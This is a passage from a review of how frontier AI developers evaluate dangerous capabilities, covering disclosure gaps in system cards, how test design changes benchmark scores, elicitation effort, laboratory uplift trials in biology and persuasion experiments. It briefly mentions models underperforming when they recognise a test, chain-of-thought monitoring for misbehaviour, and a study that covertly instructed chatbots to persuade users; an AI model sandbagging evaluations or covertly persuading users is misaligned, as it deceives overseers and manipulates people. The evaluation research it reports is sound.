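The frameworks were also weak on two of the four design choices. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks because they concentrated on predefined categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. That focus limits the threat model. None scored above 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, which makes it hard to judge whether a danger threshold is strict enough. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification.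 Unless companies record what they changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision was sensible.

Nuclear power may be too demanding a comparison for such a young field, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage. They scored written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore.

### What changed in 2026

Newer studies cover more companies and models, but none described here repeats the STREAM comparison on 2026 system cards, so they don't establish whether developers have filled the seven gaps.

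The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to covering what evaluation reports disclose about their own design. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3. The risk assessment section has separate indicators for dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, uplift trials and independent review. In this section, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The other four, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, failed.

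Three of the four companies that had published no biological risk evaluations a year earlier still got the lowest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. The fourth, xAI, had since published evaluations, though the institute noted that they included no data on AI research. The institute credits Anthropic with strong elicitation and Meta with publishing more about its threat modelling. It also finds that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority, much as Stelling and colleagues had found. The grades combine what a company did with how well it reported it, and each expert could weight the evidence differently, so the grades measure disclosure less directly than the STREAM scores do.

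A more informative system card can also expose gaps in a company's testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran its final tests on the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released, which is good practice, but didn't evaluate chemical risks.

Outside evaluators have also begun to publish more. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* refers readers to a technical report with all its benchmark scores and a full description of its methods. STREAM gives a developer no credit for information published elsewhere, so a system card's low score can now understate how much a diligent reader could find out.

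On a related subject, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines what the three leading developers publish about whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind gave detailed results for Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic published several relevant scores. But Anthropic defines some measures differently, so the companies' results are hard to compare. The paper recommends repeating the audit with access to more than public documents.

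*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey, covers 101,843 results from AI benchmarks in general. For 96.5% of them, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had no second result to compare it with.

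Reuel and colleagues extract their data automatically from published sources. Evaluators rarely publish the decisions they made before a test, such as which protocol to commit to, alongside their results, so Reuel and colleagues left those decisions to separate records such as preregistrations. A survey of this kind can therefore cover every public benchmark and still reveal little about who designed the tests.

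## The same model tested in two ways

The details that system cards leave out would matter little if a model scored roughly the same however it was tested. One way to check is to find models that were tested twice, with different question formats, numbers of attempts, tools or computing budgets.

These comparisons vary in strength. In a designed experiment, one team changes only one feature of the test, so it can attribute any difference in scores to that feature. Many of the best-known cases are after-the-fact comparisons of published scores that disagree for the same model. Often different teams produced the scores and several things changed at once. Such a case shows that results depend on the design, but not which part of it made the difference.

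### A question format that hid progress

In April 2025 OpenAI published o3's results on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers virology troubleshooting. OpenAI used the version with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format it recommends, in which the model has to pick out all the correct answers. Reed and colleagues report that o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% in that format.

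Someone who read only OpenAI's system card would have thought o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of troubleshooting, but o3 solved about a quarter more questions than o1 in the harder format. A developer that cleared new models by comparing them with an older model judged safe would have easily cleared o3 on OpenAI's version of the test.

The harder format probably reveals more because it gives the model fewer clues. When exactly one option is right, a model can eliminate the others or pick the most plausible. Gekker and colleagues make a similar point about the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, where a lucky guess earns the same mark as understanding every option. When any number of options may be right, the model has to judge each one separately. Suppose a question has five options and the model judges each independently. It must judge about 81% of single options correctly to get 35%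 of whole questions right, and about 85% to get 44%. A small improvement in knowledge therefore produces a larger improvement in the score.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer version may have been saturated. A score of 59% seems low for a saturated test, but a test can stop distinguishing between models at scores well below 100%, for instance if many of the remaining questions are ambiguous.

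Comparing o3's 59% with its 44% is risky because different organisations ran the two tests, and OpenAI used an early variant with a slightly different set of questions. Comparing o1 with o3 within each format is safer, but chance may still have affected the results. If each version had 300 questions, the margin of error on the difference between the two models would be about 8 percentage points in either format. o3 could then have been several points better than o1 on the single-answer version too, with chance hiding the difference. To settle the matter, one team would have to give both models the same questions in both formats.

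Reed and colleagues praise OpenAI for explaining clearly how it had changed the format of another biology test, ProtocolQA. Convenience may also influence the choice of format. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, mention that software can easily mark multiple-choice answers. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automated marking can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score.

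### One attempt or ten

If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on one attempt, it has a chance of (1 − *p*)^*k* of failing *k* independent attempts in a row. Its chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@*k*, so pass@1 is the score with a single attempt.

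Anthropic once planned to count a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten tries, because it reasoned that someone could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without much trouble. But AI Lab Watch found in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI were giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of passing with ten tries, but only a 10% chance with one.

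The formula applies to one task at a time, and applying it to an average can be badly misleading. Suppose a model solves 10% of 100 tasks on its first attempt. If it has a 10% chance on every task, it will solve about 65 of them when given ten attempts at each. But if it always solves the same ten tasks and never the other 90, it will still solve ten. The published average is 10% in both cases, so a reader can't work out the ten-attempt score from it. The evaluator has to report success rates for individual tasks or run the extra attempts.

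According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research evaluation, then later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives almost the same figure, 0.73, for an experimental version of the model.

The evaluation was RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks scored on a scale rather than as pass or fail. With such scores, allowing several attempts usually means keeping the best one. For example, a model that scores 0 on five runs out of six and 0.9 on the sixth has an average of 0.15, but its best score in ten runs will average about 0.75. The average is what a user can expect from a single run, while the best-of-ten score is more relevant to a researcher who can run the model ten times and easily see which result is best.

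If Google only recalculated the score, the model and tasks stayed the same, so this comparison is cleaner than most made after the fact. The change doesn't seem to have altered Google's verdict that the model was below its thresholds for AI research, but Google doesn't explain in the model card what score would have been high enough.

### Early disputes over tools and effort

Anthropic and METR tested Claude Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset of RE-Bench. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 and METR got 0.51. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in the company's own tests, so the gap between the two testers' scores was ten times the gap between the two models' scores. Anthropic's results may have been a fair guide to which model was better while greatly underestimating both.

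Nobody outside the two organisations can say what caused the gap. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allows that there may have been a good reason. The teams could have used different prompts, tools or time limits, or counted attempts differently. Google's rescoring shows that counting attempts differently can be enough to produce an even larger gap. METR (2024) had already published a protocol with guidance on estimating capabilities when the elicitation might have fallen short.

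More is known about the other famous case, in which scores on Meta's hacking tests rose from 5% to 100%. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, which included tests on buffer overflows, a type of bug that lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The model received a program's entire source code and had to reply with a single input that would exploit the bug, without writing out any reasoning. The highest score was 5%, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

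Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, thought this set-up was unrealistically hard. Human researchers form a guess, test it and try again, so Glazunov and Brand let the models do the same. In their version, called Naptime, a model could reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, for up to 16 steps. Software then checked whether its solution worked. They also repeated Meta's original test, with one attempt and with several, so readers can separate the effect of the tools from that of extra attempts.

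| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 10 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.96 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, most of the improvement came from Naptime. Ten attempts with Meta's prompt raised its score only to 0.12, while it scored 0.71 in one attempt with Naptime. The successes with Meta's prompt were half marks, which a model could get by producing an input of the right length.

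But Naptime did almost nothing for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a single attempt. Anyone who had tried it only on that model would have thought the tools barely helped, and so would have greatly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo. Evaluators therefore can't measure the benefit of better elicitation on one model and apply it as a correction to the next.

The original prompt never told the model to exploit a bug, which seemed to hold back the smaller models. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence with that instruction, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

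This comparison is much closer to a designed experiment than the RE-Bench one, because one team ran all the versions in the table. But Naptime combines several changes, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from, for example, the debugger or the room to reason.

More careful testing can also lower a score. On a second set of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 in 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the programs had an unintended flaw that made them easy to crash. After they removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

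Unlike a developer that hopes its model will be found safe, Glazunov and Brand also wanted the models to succeed, because they were building Naptime to help with their own work. Even so, they thought models needed to improve substantially before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. Stein-Perlman agrees that the models didn't have dangerous hacking abilities. Meta's reassurance was therefore not false, but its tests were far too weak to support it. The models are now long out of date, and the results are mainly useful as a warning about method.

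### Larger computing budgets

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a model can use on each attempt. The limit keeps costs down, and for years it seemed harmless because models tended to get stuck long before they reached it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that this had changed for hacking tasks by late 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

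Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. Gains therefore continue for a long time, but each equal gain requires a larger increase in budget than the last. AISI warned that its samples were too small for precise estimates and that it couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software.

The institute then ran a much larger experiment. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same basic software for all of them. Each model attempted each task ten times, for nearly 24,000 runs in total. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended early if the model kept repeating itself. When a conversation grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and carried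 on.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
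| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Computing budget still matters in software, where the gains were small because the usual limits were already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models gained almost nothing from a budget about 600 times the usual one. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only twelve tasks and varied a lot between models.

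None of these five benchmarks tests for dangerous capabilities, but McFadyen and colleagues also analysed two sets of hacking results that AISI had collected earlier under similar conditions. One set came from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten models tested on them were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Even with this unusually high limit, the tests gave only a lower bound on the models' abilities.

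A larger token budget can change whether a model crosses a danger threshold. AISI estimates the longest hacking tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models in its July analysis, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer had set its danger threshold at eight hours, a model like these would have crossed it only with the larger budget.

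Fixed limits have such a large effect because they cut off the longest tasks first. In AISI's data, a model typically uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. The relationship between task length and token use is rough, and AISI has checked it only for hacking and software engineering.

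The problem also gets worse as models improve, because newer models generally make better use of large token budgets. A developer that keeps the same limit for years to compare its models fairly might see less and less of what they can do. AISI estimates that, for models released over the past year, progress at hacking looked about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

Results reported under the same model name can come from different versions of the model. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview (a later saved version of the same model) had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which no model had managed before. Anyone comparing these results with AISI's earlier report on Mythos Preview would need to know that the checkpoints differed.

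### Different ways to spend a budget

McFadyen and colleagues also tested the effect of feedback. After a model submitted an answer, they told it whether the answer was correct in half the runs, and only that the answer had been saved in the other half. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to submit more answers raised scores by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 without it. Feedback also helped significantly on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks.

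Whether evaluators should give this feedback depends on the threat. A hacker can often see straight away whether an attack succeeded, so a test that withholds this information is too hard. A novice who asks for advice on growing a virus may not know for weeks whether the advice worked.

Even in the runs without feedback, the scoring was somewhat generous. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was correct, including one that the model later abandoned, although a user who couldn't recognise the correct answer wouldn't have benefited from it. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

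Evaluators can also use the same number of tokens for one long run or ten short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath they raised it only from 63% to 65%, and three of the four newest models did worse with short runs, probably because hard mathematical problems need long stretches of work. Newer models generally gained less from short runs than older ones did.

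On HealthBench, giving a model more tokens in a single run made almost no difference, but splitting the budget into ten runs raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. McFadyen and colleagues counted any score above the median as a success. Testing only longer runs could therefore mislead evaluators into thinking that extra computing doesn't help with medical questions. A developer that reports only a large token budget leaves out much of what determines the result.

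This is the strongest evidence available on how test design affects results, because the same team ran the same models under controlled conditions. It is also conservative, because McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one simple set-up for every benchmark and expect software written for a particular task could get better results.

### Trying harder than an attacker could

The evidence so far suggests that evaluators often try too little, but they can also try too hard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that using more effort than an attacker would is probably too conservative and a poor way to improve safety. Testers may be able to switch off a model's refusals, consult the answer key and spend weeks on a single prompt. If a developer then restricts a model because of abilities that no attacker could bring out, the model becomes less useful without making anyone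 safer. Gekker and colleagues add that people may stop trusting evaluations that are too strict and then ignore a warning about a real danger.

Heavy elicitation can inflate a score. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a 50-task test, on average, and a tester tries 20 equally good prompts. If the tester reports only the best result, luck alone will raise the score to about 63%. To avoid this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends developing prompts on one set of tasks and reporting results from another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for development and recording the settings testers tried and discarded. It also advises testers to check for cheating, since a model with internet access may find the answers to a public benchmark.

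The usual answer, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted, is to match the effort of a particular attacker. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) notes that attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing, and that elicitation experiments can take account of this. A tester imitating a novice might use plain prompts and an ordinary subscription, while one imitating a state could fine-tune the model and run many copies together. Gekker and colleagues suggest that limits on time or attempts can represent an attacker's real constraints. Somebody has to describe the attacker first, perhaps with something like Zhang's six attributes.

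Stelling and colleagues gave one safety framework 75% for this kind of matching because it ties the resources for elicitation to those of the attackers in its threat models. They withheld the other 25% partly because the framework doesn't specify the resources it assumes those attackers have.

In hacking evaluations, it is hard to justify a small computing budget by arguing that attackers couldn't afford a large one. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10, and every run cost less than $60. The attacker in Magic's policy, who has $1 million for computing, could pay for about 100,000 average runs. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. If a run costs $10 and one in 20 succeeds, each success costs about $200. An evaluator can compare that figure with the attacker's budget.

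Skill may be a more serious limit than money, but that limit is changing too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can now write and run hacking scripts on demand. Some non-technical users may still find it daunting to install, but chatbots can help them. If a developer tests without such tools on the assumption that novices can't use them, that assumption may be out of date within months.

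Attackers also have longer to experiment than evaluators do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that someone could discover a new technique after a model's release and show that its safeguards were too weak. The effect could be large. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. Models may also underperform when they recognise a test, and evaluators can't fix that just by matching an attacker's effort.

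These difficulties are a good reason to test at several levels of effort, including some beyond the attacker's apparent means. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of results against computing budget. The high end shows what a well-resourced group might achieve, and the low end shows what almost anyone could. The developer can then mark where its assumed attacker falls on the curve and explain why. An error in estimating the attacker's budget hardly matters if the curve is nearly flat around that point, but if the curve is steep, a small change in the estimate could decide whether the model passes.

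Running many tasks repeatedly with large budgets is expensive, so few evaluators will want to test every model this way. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that is still informative by checking when extra computing no longer helps a model solve new tasks. It is also trying to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

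## Trials with human participants

A larger computing budget can show more of what a model does by itself. But most misuse threat models also involve a person, who has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the advice. Question benchmarks leave that person out, and in biology that omission greatly changes the finding.

Virologists averaged only 22.1% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, even though the questions were in their own specialities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar expert score, 21.1%, for the questions that need no images. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists, according to a post published by METR (2026). Anyone who relied on those scores might think that o3 could give a novice the same help as an expert virologist.

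### From planning exercises to the laboratory

In the first trials, participants wrote plans. In a 2024 RAND study, they planned a biological attack using either a language model and the internet or the internet alone, and the models made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. This result is now mainly of historical interest. The models are obsolete, and participants used public versions that sometimes refused to help, so the study tested the models' safeguards and knowledge together.

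Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier public laboratory trials had been very short or had ten participants at most. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use only the internet.

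The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks were pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants knew the goal of each task but had no protocol, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

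The main outcome was completing the three middle tasks. Hong and colleagues also compared the groups on individual tasks and intermediate steps.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | *P* = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | *P* = 0.025 |
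| A typical task, estimated from all the tasks together | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The models therefore didn't significantly help novices to complete the core tasks. They did seem to help with growing cells, where people who had the models succeeded about six days sooner. The result for regular attenders excludes 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, but the two groups lost almost the same number (13 and 12), so this probably didn't distort the comparison much.

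People with models also got further through the procedures. Their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend that wasn't statistically significant. The estimate for a typical task, which Hong and colleagues added after seeing how few people had finished, fits that description.

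### How much the trial can rule out

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Whether this result is reassuring depends on the statistic used. In percentage points, the 95% interval for the models' effect on the core tasks runs from roughly 10 points worse to 7 points better. The trial would meet a rule that required a developer to rule out a 10-point improvement, but not one that required ruling out a doubling, because a rise of 7 points from a base of 6.6% would more than double the number of novices who succeed. If the worry is that many people might try, the ratio is more relevant because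 it multiplies the number of capable attackers.

The trial's design is much better documented than that of most capability evaluations. Active Site registered the trial before participants started, and registered its analysis plan before the analysts knew who had used models. It also made some changes, including one after the trial had ended, when it cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. This would be alarming in a system card, but Hong and colleagues made the change before they knew which group each sample came from, and they disclose it and give a practical reason.

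The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The Forum's member companies had an obvious interest in a small effect. Blind marking of the samples protected the results from that interest but could not protect the choice of tasks or participants.

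The Forecasting Research Institute's companion study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, reports predictions by experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish, so they too overestimated both groups. They associated a worse result, a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial, with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are only judgements, but a developer has to make a similar judgement before it can turn a trial result into a danger threshold.

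### Why a high score and a small uplift can both be right

Laboratory work takes more than knowledge, which partly explains the trial's result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the trial with a study in which novices did biology tasks on a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models, which included o3 and Claude Opus 4, were from the same period as those in the trial, so the difference between the two studies is probably due more to the tasks than to the models.

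Novices may also be bad at getting help from models. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know which details matter or when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more weren't significantly better at growing cells.

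The models made mistakes too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) describes how SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks in 2026. They focused on the DNA assembly task. Its first step was to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, which can be done entirely on a computer.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded, so most of the others seemed to lack hands-on skill. However, many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

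If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, it suggests that wrong advice caused many of the failures, and better models can correct that advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written prompts better.

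The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that made the participants' work harder in some respects and easier in others. Participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker might keep going for a year. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, avoid suspicion or combine the tasks into one project. Active Site paid them by the hour with a bonus for finishing the study, and it is hard to say how that compares with an attacker's motivation.

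Who takes part also matters. Hong and colleagues' participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a July 2026 study of a pre-release model, recruiters invited more than 7,000 people and set a minimum and maximum level of subject knowledge. They also tried to give the groups similar levels of experience with language models, and obtained 527 usable red teams for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. None of the trials described here compared trained biologists working in a laboratory with and without a model, so they can't show how much a model would help an expert with laboratory work.

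Active Site has since moved on to newer work. MATS's *Active Site*, a description of research projects, mentions a 2026 study whose data could help predict how earlier participants would have done with a different model. But in November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing trials with more advanced models as future work. The best laboratory evidence therefore concerns models that were more than a year old by the end of 2026.

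### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sceptics have long argued that fears about AI and biological weapons go beyond the evidence. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the research on language models and specialised biological tools, found it immature and often speculative, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They wanted any claim of danger to rest on both a sound threat model and a rigorous way to test it. Hong and colleagues' trial partly meets the second requirement, and its main result is roughly what a sceptic would have predicted.

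Much of the disagreement now concerns how hard tacit knowledge is to acquire. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written by Jia, Bostock and Mak for SecureBio, argues that the term lumps together very different skills. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to run a whole protocol reliably takes weeks to months and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience is a weak defence.

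As evidence, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American universities awarded in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter a yearly synthetic biology competition. The trial is a better test of the argument because its novices had neither the teachers nor the working protocols that most of those graduates and competitors had.

Its results partly support both sides. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, a task that experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But over 90% of both groups failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues' recount suggests that some of those participants failed because they lacked information, so a lack of manual skill may be a weaker safeguard than the failure rate implies.

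Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. The researchers ran the instructions, passed any error messages back to the model until the code worked, and got the correct product in all three experiments. The model had done worse in simulation, and they suspect this was partly because it didn't always check its work there. So a computer-based test can underestimate a model's practical value as well as overestimate it.

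### Benchmarks in a hierarchy of evidence

Medical researchers usually trust a randomised trial more than a laboratory measurement meant to predict its result, but they still take the measurement. There is a similar case for keeping biology benchmarks. Much of the support for it comes from the work of SecureBio, which has a stake in the argument because it also wrote the virology test.

Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and developers had released new models in the meantime. The trial showed that choosing the right DNA mattered, and researchers can now use a benchmark to check in an afternoon whether each new model is better at this step. A high score is a good reason to run a trial, or to add precautions while waiting for one, but it is much weaker evidence that a novice could succeed.

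Newer benchmarks also come closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, partly because earlier tests used images selected for scientific papers, which may be less ambiguous. In *LabBench* (a different benchmark from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records from 20 points at which a real laboratory had to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but met only about 40% of the criteria. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that the models often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to use it.

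### Persuasion in a chat and over eight weeks

With persuasion, two large trials with people gave very different answers, so testing on people doesn't settle the matter by itself.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

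In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The length and speed of the AI's replies made a big difference. The AI systems wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had had eight hours of coaching. A tester who imposed those limits from the start, perhaps to make the contest fair, would have concluded that AI was no better than a well-prepared expert, even though a campaign using AI to message voters would have no reason to slow it down.

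Results also depend on when the effect is measured. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. In the donation experiment, the AI's effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied AI persuasion of people who had not agreed to a debate. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept a normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

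Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Measured as support for a specific proposal, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people, because only a third of those assigned to it had come across the topic after five weeks. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested conversation topics for everyone, which raised the figure to 60%. These additions probably made persuasion easier than in ordinary use.

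Even people who had heard the argument moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, so lack of exposure can't fully explain the gap. The chatbot's covert remarks on basic income were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing may also explain some of the gap, because people answered the survey straight after the open conversation but often long after a covert remark. Among people who'd had an opening for the topic in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was about 0.14, though Velez and colleagues warn against treating that comparison as causal.

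In both trials, a sustained conversation with a persuasive AI changed minds, but the trials differed in how often such a conversation happened. A developer would need to know both the size of the effect and how often these conversations happen. If an open conversation moves support by 21 points and 5% of users have one, average support moves by about 1 point, the same as in the covert trial. If half of users have one, it moves by more than 10. Developers can estimate how often these conversations happen from their own records. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026.

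A framework that leaves persuasion out requires neither measurement and has no threshold that either result could cross. OpenAI decided to stop tracking persuasion in April 2025, well before the trial began, so the small covert effect could not have been a reason for that decision. The result also covers only one threat. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot a deliberately restrained instruction on one little-discussed issue, and they note that further training could make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are closer to the case of a campaign or a fraudster who starts the conversation.

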